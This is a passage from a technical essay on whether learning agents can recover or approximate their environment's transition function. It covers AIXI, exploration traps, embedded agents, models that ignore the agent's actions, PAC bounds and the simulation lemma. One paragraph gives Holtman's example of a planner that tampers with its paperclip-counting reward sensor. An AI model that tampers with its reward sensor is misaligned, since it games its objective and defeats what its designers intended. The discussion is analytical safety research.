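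These results assume that the true dynamics are among the candidates, or at least that one candidate is closest to them across all states and actions. They also assume that the candidates differ enough to tell apart, and that the noise in the agent's actions is rich enough to reveal the differences, a condition engineers call persistent excitation. The agent needs less data because it makes stronger assumptions about realizability and coverage. If it assumes only that the dynamics are reasonably smooth, ln m grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and most of the reduction in data disappears.

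### The universal Bayesian learner

We can find out how much of the problem comes from limited computing power by imagining a learner without that limit. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction that considers every program. Suppose we run a universal computer on a program written by coin flips. A particular program of k bits comes up with probability 2^−k, so a shorter program is more likely than a longer one. Let M(x) be the probability that the program's output begins with the sequence x. Solomonoff induction uses M as its prior and predicts each new observation by Bayesian updating.

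To see why this works, let μ be the true process, and suppose that a program of K bits generates it. One way for the random program to produce x is to be that program, so M(x) ≥ 2^−K μ(x). It follows that ln(μ(x)/M(x)) is at most K ln 2, no matter how long x is. If we average this logarithm over the sequences that μ generates, it splits into a sum with one term for each step. The term D_t measures how far M's prediction at step t is from the true probabilities, and it is zero only if the two agree. Therefore

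E[D₁] + E[D₂] + E[D₃] + … ≤ K ln 2.

The sum has infinitely many terms but a finite limit, so the errors must shrink towards zero. For a 1,000-bit program, the limit is about 693, so the expected error can exceed 0.01 on at most about 69,000 steps in total, although we can't tell in advance which ones. Leike gives a related bound on wrong guesses. The number of extra mistakes, compared with someone who knows μ, is at most a constant plus a term that grows with the square root of that person's number of mistakes.

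M still never equals μ, because infinitely many wrong programs fit the record however long it gets, and M gives each of them a little weight. Solomonoff induction therefore converges to the truth but isn't a perfect learner, even without noise and with unlimited computation.

The problem gets worse when the learner has to act. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, introduced in 2000, is an agent that applies Solomonoff's prior to all computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The bound still holds, but it sums only over the steps the agent takes. An action the agent never tries adds nothing to the sum, so AIXI can be wrong about it forever without exceeding the bound. The robot that believed in a locked door next to the charger was in this position, since its predictions were correct for every move it made. In Leike's terms, such an agent learns the value of its own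 policy but not, in general, the value of actions it doesn't take.

A Bayesian agent such as AIXI may stop exploring, even though it takes the value of information into account. Cohen and colleagues show this with a small example. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step, and 1 from then on. The agent starts out thinking that there is a 50% chance that this step never comes, and its discount factor is 0.9. At first, trying the second action once is worth about 0.59 (on a scale where a constant reward of 1 is worth 1), while ignoring it is worth 0.5, so the agent should explore. But suppose it tries the action at step 100 and gets 0. The probability that the action will never give a reward is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.46. The agent therefore never tries the action again, and won't find out if it starts giving a reward at step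 150.

The choice of prior can also keep an agent on a bad policy. Leike constructs a "dogmatic" prior that does this to AIXI for as long as the policy brings in some reward. Even AIXI's unlimited computation therefore doesn't make up for missing coverage.

### Exploring when mistakes are permanent

Agents can be designed to explore more than AIXI. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy approaches the best possible value with probability 1. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents such an agent, Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. The proof covers agents with a bounded horizon, which don't look further and further ahead as time passes.

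This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because "best possible" means best from the agent's present position. A robot in the cellar counts as optimal if nothing it could do there would bring more reward. Cohen and colleagues proved that agents with this guarantee are likely to end up somewhere like the cellar. Their theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to stay close to the maximum reward forever. Under that assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually causes the event or the event becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", with no recognizable opportunity left to destroy itself.

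The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it tried some course of action only a finite number of times, although it kept getting the chance. Another computable environment is identical up to that point, but one more try there would bring maximum reward forever. The agent can't tell the two environments apart without that extra try, so in the second one it would fall short of the optimum forever. This contradicts the guarantee, so the agent must try every course of action infinitely often as long as it keeps getting the chance, including those that might destroy it. If each attempt has at least some fixed chance ε of destroying it, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which goes to zero as n grows.

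The theorem also applies to perfect learning. An agent that was certain to recover S in every computable environment and then planned with it exactly would be strongly asymptotically optimal, so it would have to take the same risks.

The proof requires an agent that can't exclude any computable environment in advance, so agents with prior knowledge can avoid its conclusion. A person who knows some physics, for example, can rule out that the next fall will lead to paradise. But this knowledge has to come from somewhere. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that its performance at least matches the mentor's in the long run, while the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. However, Mentee isn't guaranteed to learn about anything the mentor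 avoids, and somebody has to find a trustworthy mentor.

### Learners smaller than their worlds

So far the agent has been separate from its environment, as Holtman's compute core is. Leike calls this the dualistic model. He considers it accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, but often wrong for agents in the real world, which are part of their environment. AIXI is an extreme case. It considers only computable environments, and none of them could contain it because AIXI itself is not computable.

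Demski and Garrabrant call an agent that is part of its environment an embedded agent. If such an agent stored a complete description of its environment, the description would have to include the agent, and therefore itself. An agent with n bits of memory cannot store that description, because it needs n bits for the agent's own memory and more for everything else.

This makes a complete record of the world's present state impossible, but S is a rule, and a rule can be much smaller than the world it governs. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses Conway's Game of Life as an example of an environment large enough to contain agents. The game runs on an infinite grid of black and white cells, where each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The rule is the same everywhere, so it fits into a table of 2^9 = 512 one-bit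 entries, or 64 bytes.

An agent inside the Game of Life could therefore know S exactly. But to predict a single cell 100 steps ahead, it generally needs to know the present colours of 201 × 201 = 40,401 cells and then compute the result. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent might know the true physics of its world and still be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. So even a perfect learner, in Holtman's sense, can make poor predictions if it is small compared with its environment.

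In 2024, Javed and Sutton proposed the "big world hypothesis", which is that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Such an agent has to choose what to remember and what to forget, and it may do better to keep adjusting a rough model to its current surroundings than to settle on a fixed one. This conflicts with perfect learning, which requires that L eventually stop changing.

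Other researchers have modelled this situation by giving the agent an explicit limit, such as a cap on its memory. Lewandowski and colleagues consider such limits ad hoc, and instead derive the limit from the agent being embedded in its environment. Their agent is a machine that runs inside a larger computation, so its memory is always finite and there are always patterns of behaviour it can't produce. They define a goal called interactivity, which is high if the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. They prove that an agent with this goal does worse if it stops learning, however large it is. In their experiments, a network with only linear layers sustained its interactivity, and reached higher levels when it was deeper, while the interactivity of a standard nonlinear network collapsed.

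The proof is less general than the hypothesis because it assumes a goal that requires continued learning. Once an interactivity-seeking agent can predict its own behaviour without further learning, its score drops to zero. But a robot whose only goal is to reach the charger in a ring of four rooms can stop learning once L is right. Lewandowski and colleagues describe the link between interactivity and the ability to adapt as speculative.

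*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis, on which the world stays too big for learned models, with the "Platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024). One argument for the Platonic hypothesis is that neural networks tend to find simple functions that explain their data, and that larger networks should converge on a smaller set of solutions. If so, a network with enough varied training might learn the function that generates reality. The two hypotheses are partly compatible, because a world can have a simple rule and an enormous state, as the Game of Life does. But even if all large networks converged on the same model, it might be only one of many that are observationally equivalent to S.

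### Why board games are still learnable

A large number of states doesn't by itself prevent exact recovery. Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, so there are about 10^172 possible arrangements (not all of them legal). No agent could visit more than a tiny fraction of them, but the rules fit on a page, and a short program can apply them exactly.

Go meets the premises unusually well. The rules are easy to express in a programming language, so a learner that searches through programs has the correct one among its candidates. The players can see the whole board. A few moves are illegal because they would recreate an earlier position, so the state has to include some history, but the players have seen that too. A lost game has no effect on the next one, so there are no traps. The rules stay the same, and because they treat most parts of the board alike, a learner needs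 much less data. Computing the result of a single move is easy, although nobody can compute perfect play. Chess meets the premises in much the same way, and its state also includes some history.

This is an exception to the claim that complex environments rule out exact learning, but a limited one, because the programs that Lehrach and colleagues tested came from a language model that had read the rules. A learner that only watches games can easily miss a rule that applies once in ten thousand games.

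The exception also covers only the rules. When an agent plays a match, its environment includes the opponent, and the agent's next position depends on the opponent's reply. If S includes how the opponent chooses moves, most of the difficulties come back. The opponent's plans are hidden, their style may change as they learn, and they may be working from a model of the agent.

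## Reasonable learning: approximating the transition function well enough

Since exact recovery is impossible in most complex environments, Holtman also defines a weaker standard. He calls a learning system 𝓛 reasonable if there is a time t_p such that

for all t ≥ t_p: P(𝓛(O_t) ≈ S) = 1.

The definition of a reasonable learner differs from that of a perfect learner only in using ≈ instead of =. Here, L ≈ S means that L passes a test of whether it approximates S well enough, and Holtman leaves the test to be chosen for each application. His example for a real system is a benchmark that compares L with S, on which L must reach a minimum score.

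Unlike =, the relation ≈ isn't transitive. Suppose two models count as close if their failure rates differ by at most 0.05. Then 0.20 ≈ 0.25 and 0.25 ≈ 0.30, but 0.20 and 0.30 aren't close. So one L can approximate two environments well enough even if they don't approximate each other.

### What ≈ leaves open

To apply the definition, somebody has to decide what to compare, over which states and actions, with what weights, and with what tolerance. These decisions can reverse the verdict on the same model. Take the robot in the plain ring whose L has only one mistake, an imaginary locked door anticlockwise from room 1:

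| What the test measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the 32 entries that are right | 93.75% |
| Share of the 8 state-action pairs that are right | 87.5% |
| Share of right predictions while the robot circles clockwise | 100% |
| Largest error in any entry | 1, the maximum |

With a pass mark of 90%, L passes the first and third tests but fails the second. It gets the worst possible score on the fourth measure.

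An error measure in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) makes most of these decisions explicit. The tester draws situations from one probability distribution and candidate actions from another, so the actions needn't be the ones the agent usually takes. For each situation and action, the measure compares the true probabilities of what happens next with the predicted ones using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average amount by which the prediction's logarithmic score falls short of the best possible score. The tester still has to choose the two distributions and the tolerance.

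### The record-only criterion and the full criterion

A record-only criterion requires L to fit the transitions the agent has seen so far, while a full criterion requires it to fit every action in every state. An agent can check the first criterion by itself, but the second also covers actions it has never tried. Holtman shows that the record-only criterion is too weak by describing two models that can satisfy it perfectly and still fail the full one.

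The first is a giant lookup table that stores the next state for every state in the record. In a rich environment the same state rarely occurs twice, so each stored state has a single successor and the table reproduces the whole record. It doesn't use the action, and it has no information about states outside the record. A table that also stored the actions would still lack those states.

The second model ignores the given action and predicts the result of the agent's usual one. If π is the agent's usual policy, we can write this model as

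L⁻(s′, s, a) = S(s′, s, π(s)).

The action a appears on the left but not on the right. Holtman describes how an advanced agent could end up with such a model. It might learn about its own compute core by observing it or by reading its design documents on the internet. L could then contain a model of the core, and that model's output, instead of a, could drive the actuators in the planning world.

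### A robot that has only moved clockwise

Suppose the robot in the plain ring has only ever moved clockwise. L⁻ then predicts the next room clockwise for both actions:

| Room | L⁻, either action | S, clockwise | S, anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

L⁻ agrees with every transition in the record, whether the robot has made four moves or four million. But it is wrong for all four anticlockwise pairs. (The ring is so small that a lookup table of the record makes the same predictions.)

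If the charger is now in room 4 and the robot is in room 1, both actions lead to room 2 in the planning world and have a value of 0.81, so the planner uses its tie-breaking rule. If the rule favours "clockwise", the robot takes the long way round and, as with the imaginary locked door, never sees the move that would correct L. If the rule favours "anticlockwise", the robot arrives in room 4, which L⁻ had given a probability of 0, and the record has its first counterexample.

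### Ignored actions in current world models

Researchers have found milder forms of this failure in models that learn from recorded behaviour. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) explains that if one policy produced all the data, a model can fit them by learning what usually happens next in each state. Where the policy nearly always picks the same action, the action input adds almost nothing to the fit. For example, in a task called Push-T, an agent pushes a block to a target position, so an expert far from the block almost always moves towards it. A model that learned from such experts did badly when it had to steer around the block instead, although this required only familiar movements.

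Nam and colleagues also took states from the training data, replaced the expert's action with others, and measured how much the model's internal prediction changed. In all four environments, the prediction changed less where the expert's goal left little choice of action. They point out that a model with low sensitivity to the action can still be accurate. A model that swapped "clockwise" and "anticlockwise" would be very sensitive to the action but always wrong.

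In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) use a similar test on a world model with 350 million parameters. They shuffle the actions among recorded transitions, so that most transitions have the wrong action, and measure how much the prediction error rises. If it rises by less than 10%, they count the model as ignoring the actions.

The training objective can contribute to the problem. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) describes an objective that requires the model to match an encoding of the real trajectory. That trajectory already contains the effect of the action, so the model can succeed without using its action input.

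### Testing actions the agent would not take

A reader of Holtman's paper asked online why a model that worked from the agent's predicted action had to differ from S, since it might predict the given actions correctly. Holtman replied that we should judge L mainly on a separate test set, as in supervised machine learning, and not on how well it fits the record. To build this set, a tester puts the environment into a chosen state, carries out a chosen action and observes the next state. The crucial tests use an action that the agent's software would definitely not take in that state. L⁻ will probably be wrong on these tests because it predicts the result of the agent's usual action. In the ring, one test is enough. The tester carries the robot to room 1 and sends it anticlockwise, and it arrives in room 4, while L⁻ predicts room 2.

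He connected this to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists decide between competing theories mainly through new experiments that could prove one of them false. L⁻ and S are like two theories whose predictions have matched so far, and the anticlockwise move is an experiment for which their predictions differ. He also presented such testing as the standard engineering answer to the "five-and-ten problem" from research on embedded agents, in which an agent choosing between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill uses knowledge of its own choice to draw a false conclusion about what the other choice would bring.

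He thinks the Bayesianism common among researchers influenced by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives too little weight to Popper's ideas, but the contrast is probably less sharp than he suggests. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of general learning agents, presents Bayesian induction as a generalization of Popper's conjecture and refutation, because a hypothesis loses all its weight once something it ruled out happens. A Bayesian robot with both L⁻ and S among its candidates would drop L⁻ after one anticlockwise move, just as a follower of Popper would. Neither could drop it before that move, but Popper adds an emphasis on actively making it.

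Setting aside part of the record for testing, as is common in machine learning, isn't enough. If the tester holds back every fifth transition of the clockwise robot, all of these transitions are clockwise too, and L⁻ scores 100%. *Kairos* (2026), a report on a world model for robots, proposes a more thorough test as future work. The tester starts from the same state several times, takes a different action each time, and compares the real outcomes with the predicted ones. The tester also checks whether the model ranks the actions in the right order. This test is easy to run in a simulator, which the tester can reset. A real environment may not allow resets, and some actions are too dangerous to try.

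### Random exploration and a preference for simple models

A held-out test can expose L⁻, but the learning system also needs a way to avoid producing it. Holtman concludes that the system has to rely on more than the record. Designers usually build in a form of Occam's razor, so that the system chooses the model with the shortest definition among those that fit the record equally well.

This works well against lookup tables. A table that stores every move separately uses two bits per move to name one of four rooms, so 1,000 moves take 2,000 bits. The rule "clockwise adds one, anticlockwise subtracts one" stays the same length however long the record gets.

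But for the clockwise robot, Occam's razor favours the wrong model, because "always add one" fits the record and is shorter than the true rule. Holtman expects the preference for simplicity to work if the record is large enough, especially if it includes random exploration. Once the record includes anticlockwise moves, a model that ignores the action needs a separate exception for each of them, while the true rule covers them all.

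Suppose the robot always plans to move clockwise, but takes a random action on 10% of its steps. Half of these are anticlockwise, so anticlockwise moves make up about 5% of the record. The chance that the first 100 steps include none is about 0.6%. However, "always add one" still fits 95% of the record. A learning system that tolerates a few per cent of errors could keep this rule, and a tester could accept it if the test came from the same record and had a pass mark of 90%. Giving both actions equal weight helps prevent this.

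Without exploration, a preference for simplicity may not be enough even in the long run. AIXI can stay wrong forever about actions it doesn't take, and according to *Exploration Potential* (2016), so can a learner that picks the model giving the shortest description of the data. An extreme case is the "dogmatic" prior, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes as a strong belief that any departure from a certain policy will end all reward, so the agent never makes the observation that would correct it.

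Random exploration doesn't always produce the most useful data. Hansen and Wang gave their model ten unfamiliar tasks and trained it further on 50 recorded trajectories per task from different sources. The shuffle ratio in this table is the error with shuffled actions divided by the error with the correct actions. The planning score runs from 0 to 1.

| Source of the new data | Shuffle ratio | Planning score |
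|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 0.276 |
| An agent that did nothing | 1.55 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 2.00 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity (seeking out likely errors) | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 2.04 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 2.42 | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | 2.34 | 0.390 |

Random data made the model much more responsive to actions, but it planned no better than it had without new data. Hansen and Wang suggest that random actions don't guarantee broad coverage, and that a task uses only a narrow part of the state space, which random behaviour may rarely reach. They averaged the planning scores over only three episodes per task, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

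### When the agent sees only sensor readings

An agent with limited sensors never observes the full state, so it can't compare predicted states with real ones. The two may not even have the same format, because a planning world might represent a building as a list of numbers. For this case Holtman compares sensor readings. One function, sr, extracts the readings from a real state, and another, srp, extracts the corresponding readings from a state of the planning world. For every real state s and every action a, his criterion requires

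P(sr(S₀) ≈ srp(Z₀)) = 1 and P(sr(S₁) ≈ srp(Z₁)) = 1,

where S₀ and S₁ are the real states before and after the action, and Z₀ and Z₁ are their counterparts in the planning world. This ties the planning world to things the agent can measure. Since it covers every action, it rejects L⁻ whenever the sensors can show the difference.

A model that ignores the agent's actions can still pass a test if different actions lead to the same readings. In the plain ring, for example, every move changes the colour of the room. If the camera shows only whether a room is red or blue, a model that ignores the action passes for every state and every action as long as the charger is off. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) reports a milder case in a small two-dimensional simulation. The simulated world greatly reduced the differences between the actions'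 effects, and converting its states into observations erased many of the remaining differences. The model then weakened the visible differences further. A tester should therefore check that the actions lead to different readings before blaming the model.

The criterion also puts few constraints on what lies behind the readings. Holtman allows the planning world to be "almost a black box" apart from srp, so the planning world may or may not contain knowledge about the agent's own compute core, and the criterion doesn't determine whether such knowledge is correct. As written, the criterion also covers only one step. A planner that looks further ahead uses transitions out of predicted states such as Z₁, and the criterion doesn't test those transitions. A model could get the first step right in every case and then always place the robot at the charger on the second. The designer can fix this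 by comparing readings over whole sequences of actions.

Chance causes another difficulty. In the slippery ring, suppose L equals S, and the real and predicted robots slip independently. Their colours after one move match only if both succeed or both slip, with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Even a perfect model would fail if ≈ compared single readings, so in a noisy environment the criterion should compare the probabilities of the readings.

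The record can mislead the agent if it comes from someone who could see more than the agent. Suppose a human operator who knows the room numbers drives the robot to the charger by the shortest route, going anticlockwise from room 1 and clockwise from room 3. The camera shows a red room in both cases, so in the record either move from a red room always reaches the charger. But if the robot starts in one of these rooms at random and chooses for itself, either move succeeds only half the time. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) says that predictions from recorded driving match the results of choosing an action only if the recorded action carries no information about the world that isn't already in the recorded history. A human driver who brakes for something the cameras missed would violate this condition.

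An accurate model can also lead a planner away from what its designers wanted. Holtman gives the example of an agent that earns reward according to a sensor that counts paperclips. An accurate model would predict that tampering with the sensor raises the count, so the planner might choose to tamper even though the model meets the criterion for reasonable learning.

### Why the definition needs a confidence level

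The definition of a reasonable learner still requires probability 1, so the shared-records proof applies to it with a small change. Suppose that, for each length, there is a record that both of two environments can produce, and that no single L approximates both environments well enough. Given a shared record, 𝓛 would have to output an L that does, which is impossible. So no learning system is reasonable for both environments.

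Moves fail with probability 0.2 in one building and 0.3 in the other. If the tolerance is 0.04, no estimate is close enough to both rates, so no learner can meet the definition. If the tolerance is 0.05, a learner that always outputs 0.25 meets it without looking at the record. If the failure rate could instead be any number strictly between 0 and 1, then for any tolerance below 0.5, some two rates are too far apart for one estimate to cover both. For a tolerance of 0.5 or more, a constant output of 0.5 is good enough. In this class of environments, then, a learner can meet the standard of probability 1 only when the tolerance is so loose that it could ignore the record.

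Random exploration, one of Holtman's remedies, causes the same problem even when the environment has no noise. It can't guarantee full coverage by any fixed time. If the untried moves could lead anywhere, L therefore can't be close to S with probability 1 under a full criterion, and the remedy fails to satisfy Holtman's definition.

The solution is to allow a small probability of failure, δ:

for all t ≥ t_p: P(𝓛(O_t) ≈ S) ≥ 1 − δ.

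With a tolerance of 0.05 and a confidence level (1 − δ) of 95%, the counting learner needs to try a move at most 738 times, whatever the failure rate. This number comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent trials is likely to be from its expected value.

The new formula applies to each time step separately, so a run that is within the tolerance at one step may leave it later. A stronger formula would require a 95% chance that L stays within the tolerance at every step from t_p on. Adding up Hoeffding's bounds for all later tries shows that about 1,800 tries are enough. The two versions were equivalent when the required probability was 1, because even infinitely many failures of probability zero have a total probability of zero.

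### Can ≈ be too loose?

The formula doesn't limit how loose ≈ can be. If ≈ accepts every L for every S, then every learning system is reasonable, including one that always outputs the table for the plain ring. So calling a learner "reasonable" means nothing until someone specifies ≈, preferably before seeing the learner's results.

But we can still show that some choices of ≈ are too loose. If one fixed L satisfies ≈ for every environment in the class, the criterion doesn't require any learning. The tolerance of 0.05 for the two buildings is too loose for this reason.

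A planner also needs L to distinguish between actions. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* proves that if the actions have different effects in situations the test includes, a predictor that ignores the action has a minimum error that no training can remove. In the plain ring, if the test uses both actions equally often, the best such predictor gives each neighbouring room a probability of 1/2, and its Kullback–Leibler error is 1 bit. In the slippery ring, the minimum is 0.8 bits. If the tolerance is at least as large as the minimum, a model that ignores the action can pass.

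This limit depends on the weights. Suppose the actions in the slippery ring test come from a robot that goes clockwise 95% of the time. The minimum error for a model that ignores the action then falls to about 0.23 bits, so a tolerance of 0.5 bits no longer excludes such a model, as it would with equal weights. If the robot never goes anticlockwise, the minimum is zero, and no tolerance can exclude a model that ignores the action.

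Hansen and Wang set another lower limit by requiring the predicted video to be closer to the real one than a video that just repeats the last frame. On the ten unfamiliar tasks, their original model had a shuffle ratio of 1.12, just above the cut-off of 1.1, below which a model counts as ignoring actions. But its predictions were about 12 decibels worse than the repeated frame on a standard measure of image similarity. After the model was trained on the combined new data, its predictions were about 4 decibels better than the repeated frame. A criterion may need several such limits, because a model that passes one can fail another badly.

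## Measuring the approximation by statistical distance

The most direct way to define ≈ is to compare the probabilities in L with those in S, whatever the agent wants to do with them. For a fixed state s and action a, S and L each give a probability distribution over the next state s′. There are several common measures of the distance between two such distributions:

- The largest error in one probability is the maximum of |L(s′, s, a) − S(s′, s, a)| over all next states.
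- The L1 distance is the sum of these differences over all next states, so it lies between 0 and 2. Half of it is the total variation distance, which is the most that L and S can disagree about the probability of any event, such as "the robot ends up in room 1 or 4".
- The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of log(S/L) over the next states that S produces.

They can give very different impressions of the same model:

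| S | L | Largest error | L1 distance | Kullback–Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move fails with probability 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.037 bits |
| Move fails with probability 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Infinite |
| Move never fails | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.32 bits |
| Move leads to one of 500 rooms at random | 500 other rooms | 0.002 | 2 | Infinite |

In the last row, L is completely wrong, but each single probability is off by only 0.002. The largest error is therefore a poor measure when there are many possible next states. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite whenever L assigns probability zero to something that can happen. A small divergence guarantees a small L1 distance, but not the other way round. The divergence is also useful in practice because a tester who sees only outcomes can compare two models' logarithmic scores to tell which has the smaller divergence.

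Each of these measures covers one state-action pair. To measure the distance over all of S, the tester can use the worst pair or an average over pairs. The model that always predicts a clockwise move in the plain ring has an L1 distance of 2 for the worst pair, but 0.1 on average if 95% of the robot's moves are clockwise.

### Probably approximately correct learning

We can use a statistical distance to set a tolerance for the learner's error. The learner also needs a confidence level, since any record may be unrepresentative by chance. The standard way to combine the two comes from *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), which is about learning yes/no rules, such as whether an object is a table, from random examples.

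In Valiant's basic definition, the learner must find, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, a rule that has no false positives and misses at most a fraction 1/h of the positive examples. It must do this for every target rule in a class and every distribution of examples. The number of steps may grow only polynomially with h, the size of the target rule and the number of variables. Valiant used one number h for both limits to keep the results simple, and noted that two would be more precise. Today most authors write ε for the tolerance and δ for the probability of failure, and call such a learner probably approximately correct (PAC).

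Valiant illustrates this with an urn that holds a very large number of marbles. If there are ten types of marble, in any proportions, then after 2,921 random draws there is a probability above 99% that the types missing from the sample make up less than 1% of the urn. The sample will probably miss a type that accounts for one marble in a million, but the learner can still meet this standard.

That is reasonable for someone who will keep drawing from the same urn, because the error is an average over the distribution that supplied the examples. But an agent that plans with L may choose actions that were rare in its record, and some planners even seek out cases where L is wrong.

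PAC learning also limits how much computation the learner can use. Valiant pointed out that if secure ciphers exist, some rules that are easy to compute are infeasible to learn, even for a learner that can choose its own examples. An environment containing such a cipher could have a short S that no practical learner could approximate.

### Counting trials in the slippery ring

Suppose the robot in the slippery ring knows that a move either succeeds or leaves it where it is. Each of the eight pairs then has one unknown failure rate. We want all eight estimates to be within 0.01 of the true rates, with 95% confidence.

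Let p be the true failure rate of a move and p̂ the rate that the robot observes in n tries. By Hoeffding's inequality,

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ 0.01) ≤ 2e^(−2n × 0.01²),

whatever p is. The chance that at least one of the eight estimates is too far off is at most the sum of the eight separate chances, so we can allow each of them 0.05/8 = 0.00625. Setting the right-hand side to 0.00625 gives n = ln(320)/0.0002, which is about 28,800 tries per pair, or 231,000 in total. In the plain ring, one try per pair was enough.

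Increasing accuracy takes many more tries than increasing confidence. Halving the tolerance to 0.005 quadruples the number of tries per pair, to about 115,000, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% increases it only from 28,800 to 48,400. If there were a million pairs instead of eight, each would need about 87,500 tries, three times as many as with eight, and the total would be far larger.

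Hoeffding's inequality also gives a somewhat larger number of tries than needed here, because it has to hold for every failure rate, including p = 0.5, where outcomes vary most. For a rate near 0.2, about 12,000 tries per pair would be enough.

### The simulation lemma

An error of 0.01 in the failure rate means an equal error in the success rate, so the L1 distance for each pair is at most 0.02. Whether that is small enough depends on how much it can distort the values that the agent computes. The simulation lemma bounds this distortion. Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced the lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* for their work on exploration. The version below is the usual modern one.

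Suppose the policy is fixed and the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the current state and action. Values then lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Let ε be the largest L1 distance between L and S over all pairs, and let D be the largest gap, over all states, between the policy's real value and its value in the planning world.

The first reward is the same in both worlds, so the gap comes from what happens afterwards. It has two sources:

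1. L puts a probability of at most ε/2 on the wrong next states. A wrong next state can change the value by at most 1/(1−γ). This counts one step later, so it adds at most γε/(2(1−γ)).
2. Even if the next state is right, its value in the planning world can be off by as much as D. This adds at most γD.

Therefore D ≤ γε/(2(1−γ)) + γD, and solving for D gives

D ≤ γε/(2(1−γ)²).

The factor 1/(1−γ) appears twice because a wrong move can spoil everything after it, and there are about 1/(1−γ) steps on which one can happen. For ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.9, the value error is at most 0.9 out of a possible 10. For γ = 0.99, it is at most 99 out of a possible 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

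If the agent also has to learn the rewards, an error of up to ε_R in them adds at most ε_R/(1−γ). *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward errors are less serious than transition errors, because their effect grows only in proportion to the horizon. The survey also gives a version of the lemma for average error, measured on the state-action pairs that the data-collecting policy visits. That bound has an extra term for how far the new policy departs from the data-collecting one, so a low average error is reassuring only if the agent still behaves roughly as it did when it collected the data.

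The lemma applies to a single policy, but a planner chooses among many. The planner may overrate the policy it picks by up to D and underrate the best policy by up to D, so its regret is at most 2D.

### A machine that breaks down

Even if the bound of 99 out of 100 is loose, the actual error can be large. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 on every step while it works, and breaks down for good with probability 0.01 per step. In the planning world L, it never breaks down. The L1 distance is 0.02, as before. With γ = 0.99, the machine's value in L is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, but its true value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.

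Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, used a pair of environments like this to find the largest error that is really possible. With known rewards, it is

1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε/2)),

and the machine reaches it exactly. For ε = 0.02, the bounds compare as follows:

| γ | Largest possible value | Usual simulation lemma | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
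| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The usual lemma gives too large a bound because it allows L to misplace another ε/2 of the probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr's bound accounts for how much probability is left to misplace, but it still allows a large error at γ = 0.999, where a machine that L values at 1,000 has a true value of 91.

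An agent could easily end up with such an L. The machine has a 37% chance of surviving its first 100 steps, and the counting learner would then estimate the machine's failure rate as exactly 0. Given a choice between the machine and a steady reward of 0.6 per step, the agent would pick the machine. It would expect the machine to be worth 100 but get about 50 on average, while the steady reward is worth 60.

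The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite in this case, so a test based on it would reject L. But L could easily pass such a test by giving a failure rate of 0.0001 instead of 0. The divergence would then be only about 0.05 bits, and L would still value the machine at 99.

### How errors compound

We can also measure how far L's prediction of the state drifts from the truth after t steps. The simplest way to bound this distance is to add an L1 error of ε for each step, which gives tε. For ε = 0.02, this bound exceeds 2 after 100 steps, although the L1 distance between probability distributions can't be larger than 2.

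A better argument is to run the real environment and the planning world side by side. At each step, we can match their random outcomes so that both make the same transition with probability at least 1 − ε/2, so they are still in the same state after t steps with probability at least (1 − ε/2)^t. For ε = 0.02, this bound is 90% after 10 steps, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500. Lobel and Parr prove the same bound by calculating the overlap of the two distributions.

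The error in total reward grows even faster at first, because an early mistake affects every later step. Without discounting, L overestimates the machine's total reward by about 0.44 over 10 steps and by 37 over 100 steps, which is more than 80 times as much.

These are worst cases, and errors build up less in many environments. If a robot in the slippery ring keeps trying to go clockwise, its probability of being in each room after 20 moves is within about 0.011 of 1/4, whether moves fail 20% or 21% of the time. Errors accumulate in the broken machine because it never recovers, but in the ring, early errors fade because the robot's earlier positions affect its current one less and less.

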